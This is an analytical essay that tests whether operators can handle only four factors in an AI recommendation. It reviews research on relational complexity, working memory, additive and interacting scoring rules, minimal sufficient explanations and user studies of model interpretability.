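Having many variables does not make a problem complex if a person can deal with them separately. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each is easy. Halford and colleagues therefore measure the most demanding step of a task, assuming that the person uses the least demanding strategy available to her. They contrast this with a puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Everyone knows the days of the week, yet most people find the puzzle frustrating, because they must relate several of its parts before they can see how to split it into steps. (Tomorrow is Wednesday.)

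They also give a test for whether splitting works. Suppose John played tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. These facts involve person, game and place, but the game alone determines the place, so two lists can store them: who played what, and where each game took place. Combining the lists recovers every fact. If Mark also played soccer at the school, combining the lists produces a false fact, that John played soccer at the school. The new set of facts can't be split this way without losing information, so its complexity is three.

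People can also reduce complexity by merging variables, which Halford and colleagues call conceptual chunking. Speed, for example, is a relation among three variables, since it equals distance divided by time, but a driver reads it as one number on a dial. This frees capacity, but to work out how her speed would change if she covered the same distance in half the time, the driver has to go back to the three variables.

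People who can neither split a problem nor merge its variables may fall back on a simpler version of it. Halford and colleagues compare this to a researcher who varies three factors but analyses them only two at a time. Most of her conclusions would be correct, but she would miss any effect that depended on all three. An operator who did the same would agree with a sound recommendation for reasons that usually hold, and nothing would alert her when they didn't apply to her patient.

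Their reasons for setting the limit at four were mostly indirect. They argued that chunks and variables are alike because both are independent units that can each contain any amount of information, so if people can process about four chunks at once, they should be able to process about four variables. They also reported a survey of 30 academic staff and graduate students who were used to reading statistical interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Asked for the most complex interaction they could interpret confidently, ten said one between two factors, 14 said three and six said four. The answer of three matches the proposed limit, because three factors and an outcome make four variables. But only 14 of the 30 gave that answer, and they were all rating their own understanding.

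Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007) later hypothesized in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* that working memory and reasoning have related limits, the first on how many items a person can keep active and the second on how many relationships between those items. Even if they are right, a person can reach one limit without reaching the other. If a screen keeps all eight readings visible, for example, the doctor doesn't have to remember them, but she still has to work out how they relate to each other.

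Halford and colleagues call the limit of four variables in their 1998 theory "soft" rather than a sharp break, partly because estimates differ between studies and partly because of how the number of units grows in their neural network model of the brain. The model represents the name of a relation and each of its variables as a list of *n* numbers. To tie *k* variables together, it needs *n*<sup>*k*+1</sup> units, one for every combination of numbers from those lists. If *n* is 10, two variables require 1,000 units, three require 10,000, four require 100,000 and five require a million. A fifth variable would therefore be very demanding, but it multiplies the number of units by ten, just as the third and fourth do.

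### The 2005 experiment

Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tested the limit directly in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They recruited 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were experienced in interpreting the kind of data used. Each problem paired a bar graph of invented data on an everyday topic with an incomplete description. Participants had to choose the wording that made the description fit the graph.

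One topic was cake. In a two-way interaction, people might prefer fresh cake to frozen, and more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate. In a three-way interaction, the size of that difference would depend on whether the cake is iced. In a four-way interaction, the effect of icing would depend on whether the cake is rich or low in fat. A participant who ignores any of these factors cannot describe the interaction correctly, so the problems are hard to split into smaller ones.

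Every factor had two values, so a graph of a two-way interaction had four bars, a three-way interaction eight and a four-way interaction 16. More complex interactions also needed longer descriptions, so participants might have done worse on them simply because they had more to read. To rule this out, the researchers compared one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions, with eight bars on each side, and one four-way interaction with a pair of three-way interactions, with 16 bars on each side. They also kept the amount of text as equal as they could. The problems in each comparison therefore had about the same amount of material and differed only in how much of it participants had to relate at once.

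Participants were significantly less accurate and slower with four-way interactions than with three-way ones. With five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell, according to the University of Queensland's news release about the study, *How much information is too much information?* (2005). One participant said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". The researchers concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of human capacity.

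Under the 1998 article's counting method, though, a four-way interaction has five variables: the four factors and the outcome. The difference probably comes from the wording of the descriptions. They were written so that participants would treat a preference for fresh cake over frozen as a single variable, which merges the outcome with the first factor and leaves four variables to relate. So the limit may be four factors if a person can merge the recommendation with one of them, and three if not.

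The results do not quite fit the strong version of the four-factor claim, because accuracy had already fallen at four. That fall fits the weak version, but the drop to chance at five is more abrupt than the gradual decline expected under it.

In the news release, Halford warned that overloaded workers may stop or, more seriously, may revert to a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. He thought the danger was greatest under time pressure and when circumstances combine in unusual ways. The experiment tested none of this. Its participants seem to have known when they were struggling, since their confidence fell along with their accuracy, but people at work may not realize they are overloaded. Halford told the University of Queensland's news service in 1998 that overload often comes to light only after the event, when mistakes can be costly to correct.

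### How well the result holds up

Thirty participants are enough to show a large drop in performance, but too few to estimate what share of people could handle five factors. Going from four-way to five-way interactions doubled the bars in a single graph from 16 to 32, so the size of the graph may have contributed to the failure. The participants also read only one kind of graph, so the results may partly reflect their skill at reading it.

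The closest thing to a replication is *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (Du and Sun, 2022), although it was designed to test whether solving word analogies beforehand helps people relate variables. In one of its experiments, 86 college students worked on cake problems modelled on those of 2005, each with four possible answers. Most knew little about interactions at the start, but they received an introduction, worked examples and practice with feedback. They then answered two problems of each type, with no time limit.

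| Type of problem | Bars | Students with both answers right (of 86) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 8 | 75 | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 8 | 65 | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 16 | 63 | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 16 | 50 | 65 seconds |

The result went in the same direction as in 2005. In both matched comparisons, students did worse and took longer when they had to relate more factors. The amount of material seems to have mattered less for accuracy. Students got 144 of 172 individual answers right with one three-way interaction and the same number with two, although two interactions had twice as many bars. Students had more practice by the time they reached the two interactions, which may have hidden some effect of the extra bars.

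But the students handled four-way interactions better than one might expect at the limit of human capacity. Fifty of the 86 got both problems right after less than an hour with the task. If all of them had guessed among the four answers, about one in 16, or five or six students, would have done so. They needed more than a minute per problem on average, about twice as long as the doctor has. Students who had earlier filled in the missing words of analogies solved the four-way problems in about 60 seconds, while those who had only judged finished analogies took 70, with no clear difference in accuracy.

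Du and Sun did not test five-way interactions. The strong version of the claim depends most on performance falling to chance at five, and the evidence for that still seems to come only from the original 30 people.

Four variables gave people almost no trouble in a different task from the same paper. The researchers gave 220 students statements such as "B is less than G" and asked them to put the letters in order without making notes. The students averaged 9.66 correct answers out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four, a small but statistically significant difference. People can easily build up an order one letter at a time, whereas Halford's team had chosen interactions because people can't deal with them that way. That choice makes the interaction experiment a better measure of capacity, but a worse guide to tasks that people can split.

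Training also helps people read such graphs. Ali and Peebles (2018), in *The effect of graphical format and instruction*, tested psychology students on graphs of three variables, such as one showing how much carbon dioxide plants from Quebec and Mississippi absorb when chilled or not chilled. Half the students had bar graphs and half had line graphs. All then attended a 25-minute lecture on reading their format, and 76 returned two weeks later for a second test. Scores improved substantially. Students with bar graphs did better than those with line graphs both before and after the lecture, and the format explained about 17 per cent of the variation in scores.

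Students improved mostly on easier questions, such as finding a value or comparing averages. On questions about interactions and the overall effect of each factor, neither group's gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Both groups had a lecture, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. The three variables were also just two factors and an outcome, which allows only a two-way interaction. The study therefore can't show that training raises the limit, but it does show that students misread much simpler graphs for reasons unrelated to a limit of four, including whether the graph uses lines or bars.

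Experienced readers have less trouble with the format. Peebles and Ali (2015), in *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs*, gave two-factor graphs to academics in psychology and cognitive science and found that they did equally well with bar and line graphs. Such readers learn to recognise a few common shapes, such as crossed lines, which mean that the effect of one factor reverses when the other changes, and parallel lines, which mean that the factors do not interact.

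This suggests another explanation for the 2005 results. Halford's participants were used to interpreting interactions and may have recognised the simpler ones by their shapes. Researchers rarely publish five-way interactions, so hardly anyone has learned what they look like. Some of the failure at five may then reflect a lack of practice rather than a fixed limit. To separate the two, researchers would have to train people on five-way interactions for weeks and test them on new ones, while checking that they had not found a way to split the problem.

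### Fixed slots or a shared resource

Psychologists also disagree about what limits working memory. Some think it has a fixed number of slots, each holding one item. Others think it is a resource that a person divides among all the items they are holding in mind, so each additional item leaves less for the rest.

To compare the two accounts, researchers often show people some coloured squares for a moment and then ask them to pick the colour of one square from a colour wheel. If a person with four slots sees six squares, the slot account predicts that she will remember four colours well and know nothing about the other two, so her answers will be a mixture of near misses and guesses. The resource account predicts that she will remember all six colours, but less precisely than if she had seen three, and three slightly less precisely than two, so there is no particular number of squares at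 which memory fails.

The accounts are hard to tell apart in practice. Supporters of slots can let one item fill two slots when some are free, so that precision falls gradually as items are added, up to the limit. Supporters of a shared resource can say that some items get so little of it that people might as well guess.

Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, reports two experiments that he analysed with two models, one based on separate memory states and the other on continuous strength. Participants remembered lists of words and then had to produce one word chosen at random from each list. They made more errors with longer lists, but their wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list and very rarely words that were not on it. Oberauer concludes that they still remembered the words but had lost track of which word belonged where. If the same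 thing happens with medical readings, an overloaded doctor who looks away from her screen may remember seeing 110 but mistake the man's blood pressure for his pulse. The system gives two points for a pulse of 110 and none for a blood pressure of 110.

A third possibility is that time sets the limit. Uittenhove and Vergauwe describe an idea, more than 40 years old, that people keep items active by repeatedly going through them, and can hold as many as they can get through in one short cycle. The limit of four would then result from how fast people can do this. Someone who needed longer for each item, for example because it was unfamiliar, would hold fewer.

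These accounts have different consequences for a hospital that wants to set a limit of four factors. If working memory has slots, a doctor with four of them can't hold a fifth reading, so the limit makes sense when that doctor must rely on memory. It would be too lenient for a colleague with three slots and too strict for one with five.

If working memory is a shared resource, the hospital has no reason to choose four over three or six. The doctor has to remember each reading precisely enough for the decision, and the closer a reading is to a threshold, the more precisely she has to remember it. The man's lactate is 3.1 and the system gives points above 2, so she can safely remember it as "about 3". If his breathing rate were 23 and she remembered it as "low twenties", she could not say whether it was above the threshold of 22. She might therefore manage six readings that are all far from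 their thresholds but make a mistake with three that are close.

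## Does a recommendation with five factors make a person hold five things in mind?

The argument's first premise is that an operator must consider a recommendation's factors together to understand it. *How many variables can humans process?* cannot support that premise, because the researchers used only problems in which people had to consider the factors together. Their experiment doesn't show how often understanding a recommendation with five factors requires considering all five at once.

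That depends largely on whether the factors are additive or interact. Factors are additive if their effects sum, so an operator can judge each one separately. In the hospital's scoring system, for example, a lactate above 2 adds two points whatever the other readings are. Pulse and beta blockers interact, because the effect of a pulse reading depends on whether the patient takes beta blockers.

### How much a fifth factor adds

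Suppose each factor has only two values, such as fever or no fever. An additive rule for fever and a fast pulse needs three numbers, called parameters: the score of a patient with neither, the points for fever and the points for a fast pulse. If fever and pulse interact, the rule needs a fourth parameter, because the score of a patient with both is no longer the sum of the first three. An additive rule for *n* such factors has *n* + 1 parameters, while a rule with every possible interaction has 2<sup>*n*</sup>, one for each combination of values.

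| Factors | Parameters, additive rule | Pairs that could interact, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | Parameters, every interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | 32 |
| 8 | 9 | 28 | 256 |

A fifth factor therefore adds one parameter to an additive rule but 16 to a rule with every interaction. Many rules fall in between. A rule with eight factors that allows interactions between every pair, but not among larger groups, has 37 parameters: a starting score, eight separate effects and 28 pair effects.

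These figures measure how much there is to know about a rule, not how much the doctor must keep in mind for one patient. If she had a table of all 256 combinations, she could look up the man's score without relating the factors to one another. She would need to relate them only to explain the score or to say what would change it.

With an additive rule, even that takes little capacity. Halford and colleagues treat the addition of two numbers as a relation among three variables, the two numbers and their sum. A doctor working out a score adds the points for each reading to a running total, so she never has to relate more than three variables at once. Their measure counts only the most demanding step of a task, so a sum of eighty factors is longer than a sum of two but no more complex. The interaction between pulse and beta blockers also involves three variables, since the points are the third.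 The doctor can therefore work through all eight factors in the hospital's system without reaching the limit of four.

Halford and colleagues also describe an experiment in which young children found the same rules harder to use when they had to combine them. The rules gave the order of coloured blocks in a tower, such as "red above green" and "green above blue". The children could build the tower by following one rule at a time, but to predict whether red or blue would be higher, they had to combine two. The researchers then varied how many rules went into a single decision while keeping the format the same. The number of rules per decision explained most of the differences in performance, and whether the children built or predicted no longer made a significant difference.

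A yes-or-no recommendation is never additive, even if the score behind it is. Whether two more points send a patient to intensive care depends on how many he already has, and so on all his other readings. But the total contains everything the doctor needs to know about those readings. The man's decision margin is one point and lactate contributes two, so she can tell that the recommendation depends on lactate without remembering where the other seven points came from.

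### An aircraft with eight factors

An example shows how much the decision margin matters. Suppose an airline's system recommends grounding an aircraft if its score, the sum of eight factors, is 10 points or more. Engine vibration can add or subtract up to 6 points, oil pressure up to 5, brake wear up to 4 and hydraulic leakage up to 3. Four minor factors can each add or subtract up to 1: tyre tread, battery charge, cabin temperature and a check of the vibration sensor's wiring. A dispatcher has to accept or refuse the recommendation before the aircraft's departure slot.

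| Case | Vibration | Oil | Brakes | Hydraulics | Minor factors, summed | Total | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 18 | Ground |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 9 | Fly |
| C | −6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 6 | Fly |

In case A, vibration, oil, brakes and hydraulics add up to 18. The minor factors can lower this only to 14, which would not change the recommendation, so the dispatcher can ignore them. She could not ignore hydraulics as well, because the score might then fall to 8.

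In case B, the four large factors add up to 11, which is enough to ground the aircraft. But the minor factors could lower the total to 7, so the dispatcher has to check them too. Two of them subtract a point each, so the score is 9 and the system lets the aircraft fly. All eight factors matter here, because raising any one of them to its highest value would have grounded the aircraft.

Case C starts with the same readings as case A, including the high vibration, but the wiring check shows that someone connected the vibration sensor the wrong way round, so a high reading means low vibration. The system changes the vibration score from 6 to −6, the total falls from 18 to 6, and the recommendation reverses. The wiring check adds at most one point itself, but it can change the total by 12 by reversing the vibration score.

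That interaction also changes case A. If a wiring fault can reverse the vibration score, the four large factors no longer determine the recommendation by themselves, and the dispatcher must also know that the sensor is wired correctly. Even a margin of 8 points is reassuring only if she knows that no interaction could eliminate it.

All three recommendations depend on eight factors. The number the dispatcher has to consider depends on the decision margin and on which factors interact, and she can't determine either from the total number of factors.

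### How many factors settle a real case

Computer scientists who have studied this question for real models call a set of factors that determines an output a "sufficient reason" or an "abductive explanation". *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) gives a quick way to find the smallest such set for an additive score. For each factor, the method calculates how far the score would fall if that factor took its worst possible value. It then fixes factors at their actual values, starting with the one with the largest possible fall, until the rest could no longer change the output.

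One example is a model that predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from whether the listener likes each of four stations. One listener's score is 2.56 above the threshold for "young". Changing the listener's preference for the first station could lower the score by 6.43, the second by 5.90, the fourth by 2.49 and the third not at all. The first two preferences are enough to determine the prediction, because the other two together can lower the score by at most 2.49, which would leave it above the threshold.

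The doctor's patient is much closer to case B. With a margin of one point, the doctor can leave out one of the one-point readings (his age, temperature or white-cell count) and also his blood pressure, which earned no points and so can't lower the score. She needs the other six factors, including the beta blockers, because without them his pulse would earn nothing. If his pulse were 110 and his blood pressure 90, then pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and lactate would contribute 8 points, enough to determine the recommendation, and she would need four factors instead of six.

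There are three ways to choose those six, since she can leave out any one of the three one-point readings. Larger models can have thousands of alternatives. Marques-Silva and colleagues analysed 94,174 cases from 37 data sets. For each case they listed up to a million sets of factors from which none could be dropped, and they found about 29,000 on average. Two operators can therefore give different reasons for the same recommendation and both be right.

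In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, Fernandes and Rocha (2026) calculated the smallest settling sets for additive models trained on ten public data sets. The models could also return no decision when a score fell between two thresholds. The table gives the average settling-set size for six of the data sets.

| Data set | Factors in the model | Factors needed when the model decided | Factors needed when it declined |
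|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 4 | 2.86 | 2.60 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 4.17 | 8.00 |
| Heart disease | 13 | 7.15 | 6.84 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.69 | 2.00 |
| Spam | 57 | 28.20 | 44.03 |
| Sonar | 60 | 42.33 | 39.33 |

The number of factors in a model is a poor guide to how many are needed to settle a case. The breast cancer model has nearly four times as many factors as the diabetes model but needs fewer than half as many to settle a typical decision. Still, the results don't refute the four-factor claim, because when the models reached a decision, the average number of factors needed was above four in eight of the ten data sets, and sometimes far above. Additive models with dozens of factors often need many of them.

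Cases too close to call needed more factors in seven of the ten data sets, as case B would suggest. That comparison has two weaknesses. The diabetes model left only about three cases undecided. Also, the factors that explain an undecided case must keep the score between two thresholds, which can require more factors than keeping it on one side of a single threshold.

The method is also very cautious, because it allows for any combination of the remaining values, however unlikely. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give the example of a model with 1,000 factors, each either present or absent. The first adds 1,000 points if present, each of the others adds one, and the threshold is 1,250. If all the factors are present, it takes the first and any 250 others to guarantee the output. But if each of the others were equally likely to be present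 or absent, the first factor alone would make the output more than 99.9999 per cent certain.

An operator who accepted "almost certain" could therefore manage with far fewer factors, but she would have to know how likely the other values are. Real readings aren't independent coin tosses, and her patient may be unusual. Fernandes and Rocha also tried an older method that looks for a rule with at least 95 per cent precision. On their credit card data, its rules used an average of 0.19 factors, because nearly all the cases belonged to one class and a rule with no factors was often precise enough. Such a rule would not help an operator notice an exception.

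### Elements that a person must take in together

John Sweller's cognitive load theory, from educational psychology, makes a similar distinction to explain why some material overloads learners. Its central idea is element interactivity. In Sweller's 1994 definition, which Matuschak quotes in *Element interactivity*, elements interact if a person has to take them in at the same time rather than one after another.

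Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, use the symbols of the periodic table as an example of low interactivity. A student can learn that Na means sodium without thinking about chlorine. Learning all the symbols is difficult because there are many of them, but it isn't complex and doesn't place a heavy load on working memory. Solving 3*x* = 9 involves far fewer facts, but a beginner can't understand any symbol on its own. Chen and colleagues count 15 interacting elements, one for each symbol in the equation and its two lines of working.

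An additive score resembles the periodic table when the doctor can take the readings one at a time, while a score with many interactions resembles the equation. But "interacting" has a wider meaning in this theory than in statistics. If the doctor had to work out in her head whether the man's readings reached 8 points, she might have to keep several additive readings in mind at once, which would make them interacting elements for her. They would no longer be interacting elements if someone showed her how to keep a running total.

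Like the number of chunks, element interactivity depends on the person, so a practised algebra student sees fewer than 15 elements in 3*x* = 9. Chen and colleagues note that only two of the 24 definitions of task complexity in an earlier review refer to what the person already knows. Including this knowledge makes their own measure more realistic but less exact, because researchers have to estimate it from tests or a teacher's judgement. A hospital therefore can't use the theory to set a maximum number of factors that would suit every doctor.

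How a task is presented can increase or reduce the load. Chen and colleagues mention that people can write down some of the interacting elements, which leaves fewer to keep in working memory. Halford and colleagues use the example of adding 79 and 86 mentally. A person adds 9 and 6, then has to remember the result while adding the tens. On paper she would still have to add, but she wouldn't have to remember that result. Likewise, if a screen shows a running total beside the readings, the doctor doesn't have to remember the sum so far.

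This help has a limit when factors interact. Participants in the 2005 experiment failed with five factors even though they had the graphs in front of them. To help with interactions, a display also has to work out some of the relations between factors for the operator.

A display can reduce how much an operator must hold in mind by showing a result, such as a total or the decision margin, instead of the values behind it. Like a speedometer reading, this number hides the relations that produced it. A dispatcher who saw only "18 points" could compare that with the threshold, but she couldn't tell that the result depended on the wiring check. Whether a display can show the margin and the important interactions without overloading her is a separate design question.

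### When the operator doesn't know which factors interact

A defender of the four-factor argument can accept all this and reply that it matters little in practice. Many modern models, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are useful partly because they can capture interactions that an additive score would miss. The operator of such a system may not know whether she faces case A, B or C.

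Explanations that look additive can make this worse. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) uses the example of a system that predicts house prices. An extra bathroom adds $17,000 to the price of most houses, which are fairly small. In large houses it adds $51,000 more than that, perhaps because the fittings are more luxurious. A designer can explain every prediction with a single set of weights, which is easy to remember but inaccurate, or fit new weights around each house, which is more accurate but makes the explanation vary from house to house.

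In both explanations, each factor has a number and the numbers add up. A user who generalised from several small houses would misjudge a large one by $51,000 per bathroom. The doctor's screen has the same problem on a smaller scale. It gives beta blockers no points, so they appear not to matter, although the man would lose two points without them.

She could not rule out such surprises by checking for them herself. Even at one second per pair, checking all 28 pairs would take nearly all of her thirty seconds, and any of the 56 groups of three might also contain an interaction that no pair reveals. Unless someone tells her that the hospital's score is mostly additive, she may never discover that she can consider the readings one at a time.

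Software can't always find the settling factors quickly either. According to a summary of known results by Subercaseaux and colleagues, finding the smallest set is easy for additive models, NP-hard for decision trees, and harder still for neural networks. NP-hard means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, but these results concern the worst case, and typical cases can be much faster. For example, Fernandes and Rocha had to explain why a model declined to decide, which is also NP-hard. Their program took less than 6 milliseconds on average for nine of the ten data sets, and about 167 milliseconds for the tenth, which had 784 factors. This shows that an NP-hard problem can be solved quickly enough for an operator, but their models were additive, so it doesn't show that neural networks would be as manageable.

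The reply is therefore strongest against systems whose interactions nobody has identified for the operator, and weaker against the hospital's system, where one pair of factors interacts and a trainer could explain it in a minute. Even when a model is complex, few interactions may matter to a particular recommendation. The dispatcher in case C needs to know about one wiring fault, not all 256 combinations, but she has to learn of it from someone or something before the aircraft leaves.

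## What happens when people are tested on models with more factors?

Researchers have tested how well people cope with more factors by giving them models, rules and explanations of different sizes and asking them to predict or check the output. In the main experiments, which date from 2018 to 2022, most participants were members of the public who signed up online. Few of these experiments increased the amount of information one step at a time.

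### Apartment prices from two factors or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest of these tests, with 3,800 people in four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. They always saw eight facts about each apartment: its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, its floor area, maintenance fee and days on the market, and its distances from the subway and from a school. Some participants learned that the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others that it used all eight facts. Within each group, some could see the weight the model gave each factor, and the rest could not.

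Both models were additive and predicted the same price for all but one of the test apartments. Differences between the groups on those apartments therefore had to come from what participants saw of the model, not from the quality of its predictions.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom worked without a model. The others practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's prediction for each, giving their own and then learning the actual price. For each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict (a simulation test), saw its prediction and then gave their own. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused people.

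The table gives the average gap between the participants' guesses and the model's predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in each test. The average apartment cost $1.2 million in the first experiment and $120,000 in the second.

| What participants saw | Error, first experiment | Error, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors, workings visible | $132,000 | $12,000 |
| Eight factors, workings visible | $261,000 | $26,000 |
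| Two factors, workings hidden | $206,000 | $20,000 |
| Eight factors, workings hidden | $239,000 | $22,000 |

People who could see the workings of the two-factor model predicted its output best by a clear margin. People who could see the workings of the eight-factor model had an average error about twice as large in both experiments. Their error was also a little larger than that of people who saw no workings and could learn only from the practice apartments. An unplanned analysis found that the group with eight visible factors did worse than the other groups in both experiments.

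The larger error is hard to attribute to a limit of four variables, because the model was additive and participants could keep a running total. But adding up eight factors takes patience, and participants were paid a flat $2.50 for the session, so they may well have estimated instead.

Participants with the eight-factor model also had more information than they needed. The researchers gave both models the same starting value and the same weights for bathrooms and floor area. They then chose ten ordinary apartments for which the two models agreed to the nearest $100,000. For those apartments, the other six factors together never changed the rounded price, so participants could have ignored them and reached the same answer. But nobody told participants this, and they could discover it only by doing the sums.

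One odd factor, rather than the number of factors, may also explain some of the difference. The eight-factor model lowered its price estimate for each additional room, to correct for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people may have found this confusing or taken it for a mistake.

### Visible workings and missed mistakes

People who could better predict the model's output did not make better use of it. In the first experiment, the average gap between participants' estimates and the model's predictions ranged from $144,000 to $164,000 across the four groups, with no significant difference between the group with two visible factors and the group with eight hidden ones. On ordinary apartments, participants in every group would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

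The last two apartments in the test were unusual, and the model priced both too high. It added $350,000 per bathroom, which makes little sense for a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers had expected people who could see the model's workings, including the weight for bathrooms, to correct this mistake more than people who couldn't. Instead, in both experiments, the people who saw the workings stayed closer to the inflated price. For the other apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, neither experiment showed a clear difference in how far people's estimates were from the model's.

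In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before they saw the model, then revised their estimates. This time, people who saw the workings did as well as everyone else at correcting the mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was that participants stayed close to their guess of the model's prediction, which was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate in the first two experiments. For those who could predict the model well, that guess would have been too high. The second was that seeing the model's workings distracted people from the strange combination of rooms. In the third experiment, participants had already looked closely at each apartment before any workings appeared.

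A fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested these explanations. Participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, and everyone used the two-factor model. Some participants saw a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual. Without the message, people priced the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average if they saw the model's workings and $1.32 million if they didn't. With the message, both groups averaged $1.27 million. The difference appeared even though nobody guessed the model's prediction, so guessing can't be the whole explanation. It disappeared when the message drew attention to the apartment, which supports the idea of distraction.

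The researchers attribute the effect to information overload, by which they mean too much on the display, not too much in working memory. The effect appeared even with only two visible factors, well below any proposed limit. In the first two experiments, the number of factors had no strong effect on whether people corrected the model's mistakes. Capping models at four factors would therefore not have prevented this problem, but displaying one sentence on the screen did prevent it.

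Again, people who could predict a model well did not always know when it was reliable. The people who best predicted the model's price for an ordinary apartment were among those who adjusted too little when the model's estimate was absurd. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested members of the public. They did not record how participants reasoned, so even those who corrected the price may not have known why the model got it wrong.

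### Rules with one to five new concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, increased the size of explanations in smaller steps. They invented a system that recommends food or medicine to aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Each question gave three observations about a different alien and a set of rules that the system had supposedly used.

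*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, an earlier paper by mostly the same researchers, contains a typical example of a newly defined concept. Under one rule, an alien who is coughing or checking the news counts as "windy". Under another, a windy alien should get fruit and grains at the weekend. A participant must work out whether the alien is windy before using any rule that mentions the concept.

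In simulation questions, participants chose a food or medicine that would suit the alien. In verification questions, they said whether a given recommendation followed from the rules. In counterfactual questions, they said whether the answer would change if one observation changed.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people for six experiments, but most of them failed the practice questions. The researchers excluded those people and six others who took more than five minutes on a question, which left 52 to 70 participants in each experiment.

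Two of the experiments varied the number of new concepts (one, three or five), and participants needed all of them to find the answer. Each additional concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, or about 24 seconds from one concept to five, but accuracy did not fall significantly.

Other kinds of complexity slowed people down less. Each additional line of rules added about one second, and each additional item in a rule's conclusion added about two. Repeating the same condition in several rules made no clear difference. The length of an explanation is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty, because a line that defines a new concept can delay people far more than a line they can skip.

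People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a concept on its own line and then referred to it by name than when the rules spelled it out wherever it applied. The researchers had expected names to save time.

The result may be due to the concepts being new to the participants. Lage and colleagues call them "cognitive chunks", but psychologists use "chunk" for something already familiar. A newly invented name for an unfamiliar alien is one more thing to look up, and participants had no chance to learn it because the next question was about a different alien.

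Counterfactual questions were the hardest. They took between 9 and 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, depending on the experiment, and people made more mistakes on them. Participants probably had to work through the rules once with the original observations and again with one of them changed.

The steady accuracy doesn't show that people can handle five concepts as well as one, because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people could take longer on hard questions. The researchers had also removed anyone who struggled with the practice questions. They expected that under a time limit, the questions that took longer would produce more errors instead, and in their pilot studies accuracy had been much lower when people had to answer quickly.

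The experiments also varied the concepts while keeping the number of factors the same. Every question had three observations, and participants needed all three to answer. A rule set with five new concepts therefore made people do more work on the same three inputs. An operator could face a similar problem with a recommendation that depends on only three factors if the system combines them in unfamiliar ways.

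The earlier paper is more useful for locating a limit, because it tested every number of concepts from one to five. The researchers recruited 600 people, kept between 70 and 88 for each of six experiments, and asked only verification questions. Each additional concept added 4.6 seconds in one version of the task and 8.4 in the other. Accuracy did not fall with more concepts, and may even have increased slightly. The researchers suggest that some kinds of complexity make people slow down and think more carefully. But when the set of rules had ten lines instead of two, people took longer and also tended to make slightly more mistakes.

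### Why another study arrived at 32

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) reached a much higher limit in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They concluded that people can make practical use of at most 32 concepts, their term for visible things such as beds and lamps. They studied explanations of software that recognises what kind of place a photograph shows. One explanation of why the software labelled a photograph "bedroom" adds 4.2 points for a bed and 1.3 for sky, subtracts 1.5 for a coffee table, and continues through 37 concepts. Some existing methods use hundreds.

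Researchers recruited 125 people online and showed each of them ten photographs. Three groups received explanations with 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively, and had to say whether each concept was present in the photograph. As they answered, the software calculated a score for each of four possible places, and participants then chose the place they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw no concepts, only example photographs of each place.

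| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

People recognised a smaller share of the concepts as the list grew. They may have hurried, since the median time works out at about 2.2 seconds per concept with eight concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. But the last column hardly changes. For the three groups with concepts, it shows how often the model's prediction would have received the highest score, given the concepts that participants marked as present. Software calculates that score from their answers, so the column doesn't measure how well they understood the result.

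The limit of 32 comes mainly from participants' stated preferences in another part of the study. They saw charts of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts agreed with the model, and chose the trade-off they liked best. Of the participants, 28 per cent chose 8 concepts, 33 per cent chose 16, 21 per cent chose 32 and 6 per cent chose 64, which leaves 12 per cent for 4. The researchers did not test how well people perform with more than 32.

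These preferences depend on how much accuracy the extra concepts seemed to add. One participant preferred 16 concepts because larger explanations were only slightly more accurate. A different model would have produced different charts, and people might have chosen another number.

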